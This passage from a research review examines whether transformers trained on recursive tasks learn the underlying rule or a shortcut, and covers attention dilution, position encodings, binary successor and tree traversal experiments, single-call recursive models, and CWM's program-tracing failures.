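Altabaa and colleagues tested how well theories of this kind predict what transformers do. They worked out what seven theories imply for 19 tasks, including counting, lookup, addition and bracket matching. Then they ran three experiments. They trained small transformers and tested them on inputs of the same size as in training, trained others on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, and gave the tasks to five existing language models with reasoning switched off.

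C-RASP was the most accurate theory in all three experiments. It correctly predicted the results for 16 of 19 tasks in the first, 13 of 16 in the second and 12 of 17 in the third, compared with 10, 8 and 4 for TC⁰. However, predicting failure on every task would have been correct for 11, 10 and 15 tasks. C-RASP is therefore informative about small transformers trained on one task, but on this evidence it is less accurate for large language models than always predicting failure.

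The bracket tasks had mixed results. A task counts as solved here if accuracy reached 90%:

| Brackets | Same sizes as in training | Trained to 32, tested to 256 | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, depth up to 4 | Solved at every size up to 256 | Not solved | Not solved |
| One kind, any depth | Solved up to 64 | Solved by 1 of 135 networks | Not solved |
| Two kinds, depth up to 4 | Solved at every size up to 256 | Not solved | Not solved |
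| Two kinds, any depth | Solved up to 64 | Not solved | Not solved |

Every applicable theory predicts that brackets with limited depth should be easy, and they were within the training sizes. But none of the networks generalized to longer strings of the same depth. C-RASP can express brackets of one kind at any depth, and one network out of 135 learned a solution that still worked at eight times the training length. Networks can therefore learn the general rule through training, but they usually learn something else that fits the short examples.

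The last column may reflect the test format. At every position in the string, the models had to list which brackets could legally come next. GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks once it could reason first, but it still failed on brackets. Altabaa and colleagues think the format is probably why.

Their main conclusion is that transformers fail for several reasons, so a theory can correctly predict a failure and be wrong about its cause. For example, C-RASP can't express parity, but the networks didn't fit their training examples, which suggests a problem with training. In another task, networks had to say whether a graph contained a particular link. They failed when they were trained with feedback only on the final answer, but networks with the same architecture learned the task when they got feedback on every link.

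### When attention spreads too thin

Length can also cause trouble for a model that has learned the right rule. Suppose attention is looking for one token, perhaps the latest value of `x`, and gives it a score *m* higher than each of the *n* − 1 other tokens. Attention converts scores to weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, so the token it wants gets

weight = *e*ᵐ / (*e*ᵐ + *n* − 1)

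| Tokens (*n*) | Weight when *m* = 5 | *m* needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

In attention dilution, a relevant token receives less attention weight as the input gets longer. To keep that weight steady, the gap between the token's score and the other tokens' scores has to grow by about 2.3 each time the input gets ten times longer. But training fixes the parameters that produce the scores, so the gap doesn't grow to match.

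The right token's information can survive even when its weight is small. At *n* = 1,000, that token still has 148 times the weight of any other. If the other tokens carry unrelated information, much of it cancels out in the average. The remaining noise grows more slowly than the number of tokens, and the signal is stronger than this noise by a factor of roughly *e*ᵐ/√(*n* − 1), which is 15 at 100 tokens and almost 5 at 1,000. The bigger problem might be that the combined output is much weaker than anything the rest of the network received in training.

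If so, normalisation could help. This is a step that rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard size. Most current transformers do this before attention, and several researchers have tried doing it afterwards as well. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, trained one-layer networks on lists of up to 16 items and tested them on lists of up to 16,384. The network had to find the item with the highest priority, and the order of the list didn't matter, so position could play no part. They also tried a method that sharpens attention at test time, without retraining:

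| | 16 items | 512 items | 2,048 items | 16,384 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 99.6% | 88.0% | 62.5% | 20.8% |
| Normalisation after attention | 99.6% | 89.8% | 66.9% | 22.6% |
| Sharper attention at test time | 99.6% | 89.1% | 69.1% | 27.1% |
| Both | 99.7% | 91.0% | 73.6% | 30.4% |

The two changes together recovered about 11 of the 37 percentage points lost between 16 and 2,048 items. Part of the remaining loss may come from the task, because the two highest priorities tend to be closer together in a longer list.

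Sharpening is a better test of hidden competence than normalisation after attention because it doesn't change the trained weights. Normalisation after attention requires training a new network, so an improvement could also mean that the new network learned something different. Sharpening helped here but did not help on a dictionary-lookup task with 2,048 items (52.9% without it and 52.6% with it).

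In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on brackets. They trained two-layer networks on strings of up to 700 tokens with eight kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. Designs that normalised after attention did better on longer strings, but all the designs did about equally well on one of the two simpler string patterns they tested.

### Where a token is

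Attention by itself ignores the order of earlier tokens, so most designs add a position encoding. A learned absolute encoding has a separate list of numbers for each position. A relative encoding makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. The rotary encoding, which many current models use, does this by rotating each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position. When attention compares two tokens, their positions affect the result only through the difference between their angles.

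*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) compares rotary and absolute position encodings in a one-layer network, with everything else unchanged. The network had to copy the token just before the last one. Both versions were trained on strings of 8 to 16 tokens and were perfect at those lengths. On longer strings, the absolute version was about 7% accurate, close to the 5% expected by chance, while the rotary version was still 83% accurate at 48 tokens.

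The rotary network attended to the previous position at every length, and its accuracy fell because of dilution, so it had the rule but lacked a resource. The absolute network had learned to attend to particular positions within the first 16. Training had never adjusted the numbers for later positions, so it had no rule to apply there. Singh and colleagues stretched the trained positions over longer strings and also tried reusing the last trained position, but accuracy stayed at chance, so by the working test the absolute network had only a shortcut.

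Relative position encodings don't always solve the problem. One of them, ALiBi, gives a fixed advantage to nearby tokens. With it, the network copied the previous token with 97% accuracy, but the token before that with only 11% to 13% accuracy. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, the only network that learned to match brackets at any depth used no position encoding, which makes some sense because the task needs only counting.

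### Too much training at one length

How long a transformer trains can also affect how well it handles long inputs, even when its position encodings and attention stay the same. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer texts throughout training. With weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, the models did best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without it, they did best at 44,000 steps and then got worse.

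Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's numbers during training, reduced the problem. It worked best when applied immediately before the steps that multiply those numbers by the weights. The researchers also changed some layers of a larger model, SmolLM3, so that they attended only to nearby tokens, then trained the model further with dropout on texts of 4,000 tokens. It could then find a hidden fact with perfect accuracy in texts 64 times as long.

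This makes a failure just past the training length harder to interpret, because an earlier version of the same model, with the same layers and memory, might have done better. Dropout may also help less with code, since finding a fact in a long text is much easier than tracing a program.

### Is a layer part of the rule or part of the workspace?

All this leaves a problem for the working test, which asks whether a system would succeed with more resources and no new learning. Take a machine that handles two kinds of bracket up to depth 4. It could have a stack with four slots, or it could have a table with a row for every combination of open brackets. There are 31 combinations, counting the empty one:

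1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

Each row lists which brackets may come next. If both stop beyond depth 4, they get the same strings right and wrong, just as `count` and its lookup table did.

The stack needs one more slot to reach depth 5, while the table needs 32 new rows. The table also has to learn each combination separately, so an experimenter could test for one by keeping some combinations out of the training data, such as a square bracket inside two round ones. A pure table would have no row for them. A large enough number of combinations can also rule out a table. With eight kinds of bracket and a depth of 10, as in the experiment by Zsámboki and colleagues, there are about 1.2 billion. A two-layer network with 64 numbers per token can't store that many rows, so if it does well across all of them, it must have found a method more compact than a table.

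A transformer that cancels brackets in rounds is hard to classify as having a table or a stack, because each layer both contains the instructions for cancelling a pair and performs one round of cancelling. Adding a layer therefore adds instructions as well as room, whereas raising Python's recursion limit adds only room. If the new layer's weights come from training, the model has learned something new. If an engineer copies them from an existing layer, the result works only if that layer already does the same job at every depth.

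Ordinary training doesn't require this. A network could learn ten slightly different ways of cancelling a pair, one for each layer, and have nothing that would work as an eleventh. It would be odd to say that such a network has a recursive rule and is merely short of layers, or to call it a lookup table, since each layer handles any string at its stage, including strings that never appeared in training. Designs that repeat the same layers avoid this problem because they apply the same operations in every round and change only the number of rounds.

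Writing out intermediate steps also avoids this limit, because a longer answer gives the model more room to compute without changing its weights. For the number of layers in an ordinary transformer, testing whether written steps help gives no clear answer unless someone examines the model's internals to see whether different layers are doing the same thing.

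## Do models trained on recursive functions learn the recursion or a shortcut?

The clearest evidence for missing rules comes from small networks trained from scratch on a few recursive functions. Researchers know every example these networks were trained on, so they know exactly which inputs are new. They can also interfere with a network while it runs to find out what procedure it follows.

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, studied this for functions that use structural recursion. Such a function calls itself on smaller and smaller parts of a data structure, so it always ends. Their tasks included adding one to a binary number, which takes at most one recursive call at each step, and listing the labels in a tree, which takes two.

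### Adding one in binary

This Python version of the first function takes a number as a string of binary digits, lowest digit first:

```python
def succ(b):
    if b == "1": return "01"
    if b[0] == "0": return "1" + b[1:]
    return "0" + succ(b[1:])
```

Eleven is 1011 in binary, or `1101` with the lowest digit first. The first digit is 1, so the function writes 0 and calls itself on `101`. The first digit is again 1, so the function writes another 0 and calls itself on `01`. Now the first digit is 0, so the function changes it to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is `0011`, or 1100 in the usual order, which is twelve. The recursion goes deeper when there are more consecutive 1s at the low end of the number.

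Zhang and colleagues showed their networks only numbers and their successors, never the code. The largest training set contained every number from 1 to 131,072. Each network had two layers for reading the input and two for writing the output. Some networks used the usual digit order, and others put the least significant digit first.

To find out what a network was doing, the researchers changed digits it had already written, or moved those digits' position encodings, and watched what it wrote next. In the usual order, a wrong digit made little difference, and the network could still finish the number correctly. Position mattered much more. When the researchers moved the position encoding of the digit just before the final run of 1s to a random place, the network immediately began writing a 1 followed by 0s. They concluded that it followed a procedure like this:

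1. Find the last 0 in the input and work out how long the answer should be.
2. Copy everything before that 0.
3. Write a 1, then write 0s until the answer is long enough.

For 1011, the network copies the first 1, writes another 1, and fills the remaining two places with 0s, which gives 1100.

With the lowest digit first, the network wrote 0s until it had to write a 1, then copied the rest of the input. It used its own earlier output to determine when to start copying. When the researchers changed one of the 0s it had written to a 1, it copied everything after that point correctly in about 93% of cases.

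### The numbers with no 0 in them

The procedure for the usual digit order doesn't cover numbers made up only of 1s. For example, 11111 has no 0 to find, and its successor, 100000, has an extra digit. The network got every such number wrong. It usually wrote one 0 too few, and this error made up 91% of all its failures.

Zhang and colleagues describe these as failures they could predict. The gap is visible in the procedure, so they could predict which numbers would fail, but it is less clear that they could predict the wrong answers themselves. The three steps don't imply that the output will be one 0 short, and the researchers seem to have learned this from looking at the outputs.

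The network failed on these numbers because its rule was missing a case, not because it reached a limit on recursion depth. It was almost perfect on numbers outside the problem cases, such as 1001111, which needs four recursive calls, the same as 11111. Without the reconstructed procedure, someone could easily mistake the failures for a depth limit. Among numbers of any given length, the one with only 1s needs the most recursive calls, so a graph of accuracy against recursion depth would show a drop at the deepest point.

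Only 17 of the 131,072 training numbers consist entirely of 1s. In a longer follow-up, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, put extra copies of such numbers into the training data. They did the same for numbers like 10111, whose only 0 comes straight after the leading 1. Accuracy on these rare cases improved a lot, with very little cost elsewhere. The network had the same number of layers as before, so it must have had enough capacity for the missing case all along. (The researchers could only choose the right examples to copy because they had already worked out the procedure.)

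Both procedures are non-recursive shortcuts, as the researchers say, but a procedure can avoid recursion and still work at any depth. The first one would be right for every binary number if it also wrote a 1 and then one 0 for each digit when the input has no 0. The procedure for the other digit order is what a programmer would get by rewriting `succ` as a loop. Each 0 is final as soon as the function writes it, so no call has to keep anything for later. Like working out `(((8-4)-2)-1)` with a running total, adding one doesn't need a stack, so it can't show whether a network could manage recursion that does.

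The learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights, also affected what the networks learned. At the higher rate, one part of the attention specialised in the place where the run of 1s begins. At a tenth of that rate, it didn't. The researchers trained both kinds of network on examples with a recursion depth of at most 3, in the usual digit order. Both were almost perfect on the training examples, but the network with the lower rate did much worse on new ones. The two had the same layers and data, so a lack of resources can't explain the difference.

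### Two ways through a tree

A tree, in the second task, is either empty or a label with a left and a right subtree. An inorder traversal lists everything in the left subtree, then the label, then everything in the right subtree:

```python
def inorder(tree):
    if tree is None: return []
    label, left, right = tree
    return inorder(left) + [label] + inorder(right)
```

In a tree with `a` at the top, `c` on its left and `t` on its right, the function first calls itself on the left subtree, which gives `c`. It then adds `a`, which it had to hold until the left subtree was finished, and calls itself on the right subtree, which gives `t`. The result is `c`, `a`, `t`. In a deeper tree, the function has to hold several labels at once.

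A preorder traversal lists each label before the labels in its subtrees. For the tree written in Python as `("a", ("c", None, None), ("t", None, None))`, it gives `a`, `c`, `t`, which is the order in which the labels already appear in the code. A network can therefore do a preorder traversal by copying the labels and skipping everything else.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 random trees of depths 5 and 6 and tested them on 1,000 new trees of the same depths. The networks could do preorder traversals, but they seem to have learned a shortcut, since they attended to the labels and not the brackets. They failed completely at inorder traversals.

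Some networks only had to do one step of the traversal, replacing a call with the body of the function. For preorder, performance was worse on this step than on the whole traversal. A network that got its final answer by repeating the step couldn't do better on the whole traversal than on the step, so this is good evidence that the network was copying instead of repeating the step.

The inorder failure is harder to interpret. The test trees were no deeper than the training trees, so it wasn't a failure of depth generalization. Networks with more layers, more attention heads or longer token vectors did better on trees, which suggests that the small ones partly lacked capacity. But each larger network was also trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't relieve the capacity limit in the way the working test requires.

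Single steps of the inorder traversal were much easier than the whole traversal. For adding one, even single-layer networks got more than 99% of single steps right on strings 18 to 20 digits longer than any in training. One could run such a network repeatedly on its own output until no steps remained. But networks trained only on inputs and outputs didn't learn to combine the steps in a way that works at every depth. When they had to do two inorder steps at once, they found the label to copy by skipping a fixed number of brackets, and for three steps they used their attention differently.

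### The same tasks for pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) several older language models on examples of adding one. CodeT5, which had already learned from program code, did better overall than a general model of the same size and design. The researchers think the nested structure of code helped. GPT-2 was nearly perfect on its training examples but did worse than the T5 models on new ones.

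They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked examples in a prompt, without further training. With ten examples of adding one, each showing all the steps, GPT-4's first answer was right 30% of the time in the usual digit order and 45% with the lowest digit first. Its most common error was to keep going after it should have stopped. These are its results for inorder traversals:

| Tree depth | Answer only | One step | All steps written out |
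|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 10% |

The scores are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from only about 20 trees. Writing out the steps improved accuracy at depth 3 but made it much worse at depth 5. One typical mistake was to put the label before the left subtree, which turns an inorder traversal into a preorder one. On actual preorder traversals, GPT-4 was right every time at depths 4 and 5 when it gave only the answer. These results match those from the small networks, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may do better.

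More recent work still finds that models struggle with depth. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models struggled with deeply nested logical expressions, even when they were fine-tuned and wrote out long reasoning, because small errors carried through to the answer. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) found that transformers could fail on recursion deeper than they had trained on while handling longer sequences without nesting well, so length alone can't explain the failures. But neither finding shows whether the models followed a shortcut or lost track of unfinished work.

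### One run, two views

When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on whole functions, they provided only inputs and outputs. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also provided the steps and varied how much of a run the network could access at once.

The task was to evaluate nested function calls on single digits, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, in `add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4))`, `sum_of_squares(2, 3)` gives 13, which becomes 3, and `double(4)` gives 8. Adding 3 and 8 gives 11, so the answer is 1. The full trace of calls and returns takes 100 tokens and reaches a recursion depth of 4. Some of the functions call themselves, so a short expression can produce a very long trace.

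One learner trained on the full trace as a single sequence, the usual form of written working. The other trained on the same runs cut up into single calls, so its input contained only the current call and any values that inner calls had already returned. When a step requires the result of another function, this second learner writes a call, and an ordinary program starts the same network afresh on that call and passes back the answer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) introduced this design in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* and proved that it can solve any computable problem in pieces that each need exponentially less context than one continuous sequence.

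Both learners used the same six-layer network of about 11 million parameters and trained on the same expressions. When the test expressions came from the same range as the training expressions, the single-call learner needed fewer examples, but the full-trace learner caught up.

The researchers then trained both learners only on runs whose traces had at most 595 tokens, and tested them on longer ones:

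| Trace length, as a multiple of the limit | Full trace | Single calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 2.5–3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| 3–5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Most answers are digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The full-trace learner's accuracy had fallen close to that level by twice the training length. Occasional slips can't explain this fall, because if the learner had kept the per-token error rate it had just below the training length, it would have scored about 99% at 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, instead of 24.5%.

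In a separate experiment, the training runs had a recursion depth of at most 10. Both learners were nearly perfect up to that depth. On deeper runs, the full-trace learner got steadily worse, while the single-call learner stayed accurate at more than twice that depth.

The program outside the single-call network kept the stack, just as the Python interpreter does for `count`, and the network's input for each call was much the same at any depth. The result shows that the network had learned the rule for each call in a form it could use in deeper runs, but not that it could keep track of more than twenty open calls. The full-trace learner had to apply the same rules and also find its place among the calls.

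### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

Yang and colleagues explain the difference by assuming that a learner tends to pick the shortest rule that fits its training data. Suppose it has to recognise strings of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s (0ⁿ1ⁿ), and its training data contain every string of up to four digits. Only `01` and `0011` qualify. A rule that lists those two strings fits the data and may be shorter than a rule that compares the number of 0s and 1s, but it will reject `000111` and every longer string of this kind.

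More data can reverse the preference. For strings of up to 20 digits, the list has ten entries and 110 digits in total. For strings of up to 100 digits, it has 50 entries and 2,550 digits. The counting rule stays the same length, so it eventually becomes shorter than the list.

A full trace offers other kinds of shortcut, because it contains so much that has nothing to do with the current call. The paper has a theorem about this. Let *g* be the shortest rule that fits the training data and reads only the current call, and let *f* be a rule that reads the whole trace and also fits. Then:

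if length(*f*) < length(*g*), there is a training example where *f* is right with the full trace and wrong when it sees the current call alone

To prove this, suppose there were no such example. Then *f* would still be right on every training example if it saw only the current call. It would then be a rule that fits the data, reads only the current call, and is shorter than *g*. But *g* is the shortest such rule, so there must be such an example.

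So if a shorter rule exists, it must depend on something outside the call, even though the right answer depends only on the call itself. The researchers also proved that a transformer reading the full trace can represent the single-call method with only a fixed number of extra layers, so the full-trace learner could in principle have implemented the right rule.

The theorem assumes that a shorter rule exists, and real training doesn't always find the shortest one. The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to add every call on its own to the full-trace learner's training data. *f* would then have to get those calls right too, and it could no longer be shorter than *g*. Yang and colleagues point out that the learner might still choose a rule that depends on a call's surroundings, for instance if two rules were equally short.

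### Planting a shortcut

To see whether a full-trace learner really would take a shortcut, the researchers planted some. In one test, every expression had this form:

`add(square(square(Z)), Y)`

Here `Z` is a recursive calculation, and in training the researchers chose `Y` so that the final answer always equalled the value of `Z`. For instance, if `Z` is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1, so they would set `Y` to 2 to make the answer 3. A learner could do the addition or just copy the value of `Z` from earlier in the trace.

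In the test, `Y` was chosen differently. If `Z` is 3 and `Y` is 7, the right answer is 8, but copying `Z` still gives 3. The full-trace learner was right 7% of the time and gave the copied value 92.7% of the time. The single-call learner was right 87.3% of the time. It had no access to the value of `Z` during the final addition, because the function had already squared it twice.

There were six tests like this, with 300 expressions each. In every one, the full-trace learner got at least 99.7% right while the shortcut still worked. These are the results after it stopped working:

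| What the full-trace learner could use | Full trace: right | Full trace: gave the shortcut's answer | Single calls: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value that an earlier call returned | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number inside an earlier call | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| The sum of the first three values that inner calls returned | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| The sum of the last three | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
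| The sum of the positions where inner calls returned 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position in the trace is odd or even | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The last test is a yes-or-no question, so a score of 9.7% is far below chance and means the network was consistently following the wrong rule.

The single-call learner also made errors. In the copying test, `Y` depended entirely on `Z`, so training included only ten different digit pairs for the final addition. Pairs absent from training may have caused some of the errors.

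### Is a single call just easier to read?

The single-call learner also processed much shorter sequences. When full traces were limited to 595 tokens, the longest single call in training was 115 tokens. Perhaps the full-trace learner had learned the rule for each call, but its attention was spread over too many tokens to apply the rule in longer traces.

Position encodings are an even simpler explanation. Both learners used learned absolute encodings, which also failed past the training length in Singh and colleagues' experiment. In any trace well past 595 tokens, the full-trace learner had to use positions it hadn't been trained on. The single-call learner's positions restarted with each call, so it rarely had this problem. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the problem by adding random amounts of padding to their training examples, but Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this.

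One of the researchers' own checks suggests that input length does matter, even for the single-call learner. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% on traces more than five times the limit, but rose to 85.0% when the researchers left out runs containing single calls longer than any in training. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary slips, since a longer run has more calls to get wrong.

In the depth experiment, no call in the test runs was longer than those in training, so the single-call learner handled deeper recursion without reading longer inputs. But we can conclude little from this about why the full-trace learner got worse, because deeper runs probably had longer traces too.

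The planted shortcuts are better evidence because they largely avoid this problem. The inner calculations came from the same distribution in training and testing, so the test traces should have been about as long and deep as the training traces. The full-trace learner's wrong answers also matched the shortcut's most of the time, which would be unexpected if the cause were diluted attention or unfamiliar positions. These tests show that a full-trace learner will use a shortcut if one fits its training data, but not that a shortcut caused the collapse on longer traces, where nobody had planted one.

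An experimenter could test this by training a network on full traces, with their ordinary position numbers, while blocking its attention to everything outside the current call. If the network did well on longer traces, the irrelevant context probably caused the earlier failures, but if it still failed, the positions would be a more likely cause.

### Do the results apply to large models?

The small networks show that near-perfect accuracy within the training range doesn't reveal which rule a network has learned. That should hold for large models too, but it's much less clear how often they learn the wrong rule.

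Training favors general rules more strongly in large models. The shortcuts that Yang and colleagues planted worked for every training example, but any one shortcut will fail on many programs in a training set of millions of different ones. As with the list of strings, covering each case separately also takes more and more room. But a large model has more room for such lists, and a shortcut can persist if its exceptions are very rare, as the numbers made only of 1s were for Zhang and colleagues' networks.

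More examples of the same kind don't necessarily help. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on questions and answers without intermediate steps. The models were almost perfect on the kinds of problem they had seen, but their accuracy collapsed on new combinations, even after training on more than 10 million examples.

Large models also show some direct evidence of shortcuts. When Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues altered familiar functions, DeepSeek-Coder-33B often gave the output of the original version, much as the full-trace learner copied planted values. o3-mini rarely made this mistake, so whatever causes it must be much weaker in at least some newer models.

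Nobody has reconstructed a large model's whole procedure for a recursive function, as Zhang and colleagues did with a smaller model for adding one, and they left pretrained models to future work. But the theorem suggests a test that doesn't require looking inside a model. An experimenter could take a call from the middle of a trace that the model completed correctly and ask for its result in a new conversation, defining every function the call uses so that the model doesn't fail only for lack of information. If the model often got the call wrong there, it was probably relying on something else in the original trace.

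## Does accuracy return when the load on the model is reduced?

To test whether a model has a rule but lacks the resources to apply it, researchers can reduce the work and see whether accuracy returns. If they change only the test and leave the weights alone, a recovery is evidence about what the model already knew, just as `count` working under a higher recursion limit is evidence about the original function. If they retrain or redesign the network, a recovery shows that such a network can learn the rule, but not that the original network had it.

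### Nested calls on numbers and on strings

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) studied CWM, a code world model that Copet and colleagues trained on records of running Python programs. CWM traces a program by writing out each line as it runs and the values of the variables after it, so its record of the run is in text that it can read back.

One test nested five functions inside one another, as in `f(g(h(x)))` with two more. CWM got all 70 programs right across seven kinds of data: true-or-false values, bit patterns, numbers, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries. With strings of text, its accuracy fell steeply:

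| Nested string functions | Expected if slips were independent | Correct | Correct after rewriting the failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 28% |

The expected figures come from tests of single calls. Rahmani tested CWM on 25 string functions, ten times each, and kept the 15 it got right at least 90% of the time. CWM averaged 95.3% on these, so the *p*ⁿ formula gives an expected accuracy of 79% for five calls. A score of only 25% on five calls would correspond to an accuracy of about 76% per call.

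This comparison isn't quite fair to CWM. Some functions may have passed the ten-try test by luck, since a function with a true accuracy of 80% would pass 38% of the time. Luck can't explain the whole gap, because even 90% accuracy per call would give 59% at five calls. A bigger problem is that each function changes the string the next one receives. For example, one function turns "qgjucy" into "q-g-j-u-c-y". The outer functions therefore probably received longer and stranger strings than in the single-call tests. A better baseline would test each function alone on the exact string it receives inside the nested program.

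Rahmani attributes the string errors to tokenization. The characters "-." form one token by themselves, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters end up in different tokens, so a model that has to split the string at "-." can't find a matching token. The perfect score on single characters fits this explanation. But the string functions were also harder than many of the others. Three of the five true-or-false functions return their input unchanged and the other two flip it, so five nested calls only require keeping track of flips.

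The last column of the table shows the results after Rahmani rewrote the failed programs to give each intermediate result its own variable and replace some string searches with loops over characters. Accuracy rose by only 3 to 5 points. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the programs that CWM had already got right kept their scores, so the total couldn't fall. If nested notation had been the main obstacle, removing it should have helped more.

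None of this tests a deep stack, because each call finishes before the next one starts, leaving only one running result to keep. The same is true of the chained programs that Fang and colleagues used. The perfect scores show that CWM can read nested calls to simple functions, but not that it can keep track of five unfinished calls at once.

### Supplying the correct commands

CWM also failed on long programs with no nesting. These had five variables and up to 128 lines that each reassigned all five at once, as in `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. Accuracy on the final values collapsed beyond 64 lines. Most failures began when CWM wrote a command that wasn't the next one in the program, which made the later values wrong.

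Rahmani then supplied the correct command at each step, so CWM had to work out only the values. CWM got 90% of the 128-line programs right. If errors were independent, that would be about one wrong update in 1,200. The weights hadn't changed, so CWM could already update the variables correctly.

The original failures most likely happened because CWM lost its place in the program. There are only 120 ways to order five variables, so a 128-line program has to repeat some lines. A model that finds its place by looking for the line it copied last could easily continue from the wrong occurrence of that line.

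### What teacher forcing takes over

This is a partial form of teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the evaluator supplies every earlier step, so a mistake can't affect later steps. Rahmani corrected only the commands, and CWM seems to have continued from its own earlier values, so a wrong value could still affect later ones.

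Teacher forcing doesn't test whether a model can do the part of the task that the evaluator supplies. That part is small in a program that runs straight from top to bottom, where choosing the next command only means finding the next line, but it is much larger in a recursive function. If an evaluator supplies every line that Python executes for `count(3)`, the model no longer has to decide when to make another call and when to stop, which is most of what the rule consists of. A system that could add and subtract but knew nothing about recursion might then get every value right, so getting them right wouldn't show that a model has the rule.

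For recursive functions, experimenters would learn more by running the test in two versions, one that supplies the commands and one that supplies the values. In the first, the model would still have to recover a waiting call's `n` after an inner call returned. In the second, it would still have to know when to call, when to stop and where to resume, although the values would give some hints. If a model passed only one version, experimenters could tell which part of the task it was failing at.

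*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparisons of this kind for language models in general. It separates tokenization, the computation the model has learned, the method of choosing each output token, and the effect of earlier output on later steps. An experimenter can change one of these and keep the others fixed. For example, CWM's string errors may come from tokenization, while a single wrong command in one of its long traces causes errors in the steps that follow.

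### Shorter context or smaller steps?

Another way to reduce the load is to leave every decision to the model but give it less to do at a time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them. They must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 when *n* is 13. The prompt always explained the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

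Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways of running the same models:

- The model wrote the whole solution in one answer.
- The model made as many moves as it could, then continued in a new prompt that contained the current position but none of its earlier working.
- The model made one move per prompt, starting from the current position each time.

Prompting for one move at a time generally worked best, except that GPT-5.2 did better with occasional restarts on larger problems. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that separating the steps matters more than keeping the context short. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the one-move prompts also kept the context shortest, while a model that restarted only occasionally could still build up a lot of text between restarts.

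Even having the model make one move at a time stopped working on larger boards. Most moves had almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time from *n* = 12, and GPT-5.2 did at *n* = 15. A majority vote didn't fix these moves because the model kept making the same mistake. The hard moves were largely different for different models, so they weren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. On its two worst moves, o4-mini mostly left one checker out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 mostly added one to a long row of blue ones.

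GPT-5.2 did better on a hard move when it started from an earlier move. In one test at *n* = 15, the model wrote out eight moves at a time. It got its hardest move right 50% of the time when that move came first, 74% when it came second, and 100% when it came third or fourth. An experimenter who always started at the hard move might have concluded that GPT-5.2 couldn't make it reliably. Pushkin and Abbé think that a correct start helps the model continue correctly, which would be the reverse of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

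Their method, also called LEAD, uses this when repeated attempts at a move disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the method chooses the disputed move by a vote among these predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at *n* = 13, whereas asking for one move per prompt had failed beyond *n* = 11.

CWM updated its five variables reliably but chose the wrong command. In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, o4-mini mostly chose the right move but then wrote down the new position incorrectly, so supplying the correct moves would have helped it little. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, its errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move. Numbering the checkers might therefore have helped more, as Pushkin and Abbé suggest, but they didn't try it.

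Neither puzzle requires a stack when the model plays this way. The model could work out each Tower of Hanoi move from the current position without tracking earlier calls, although programmers often solve the puzzle with a recursive function.

### Erasing finished work

Writing out every step uses up the space a model has for its answer. On HumanEval, 4.1% of CWM's runs reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens before they finished, almost as many as ended in a wrong answer (4.5%). Much of a long trace consists of the details of finished calls, which later steps don't need.

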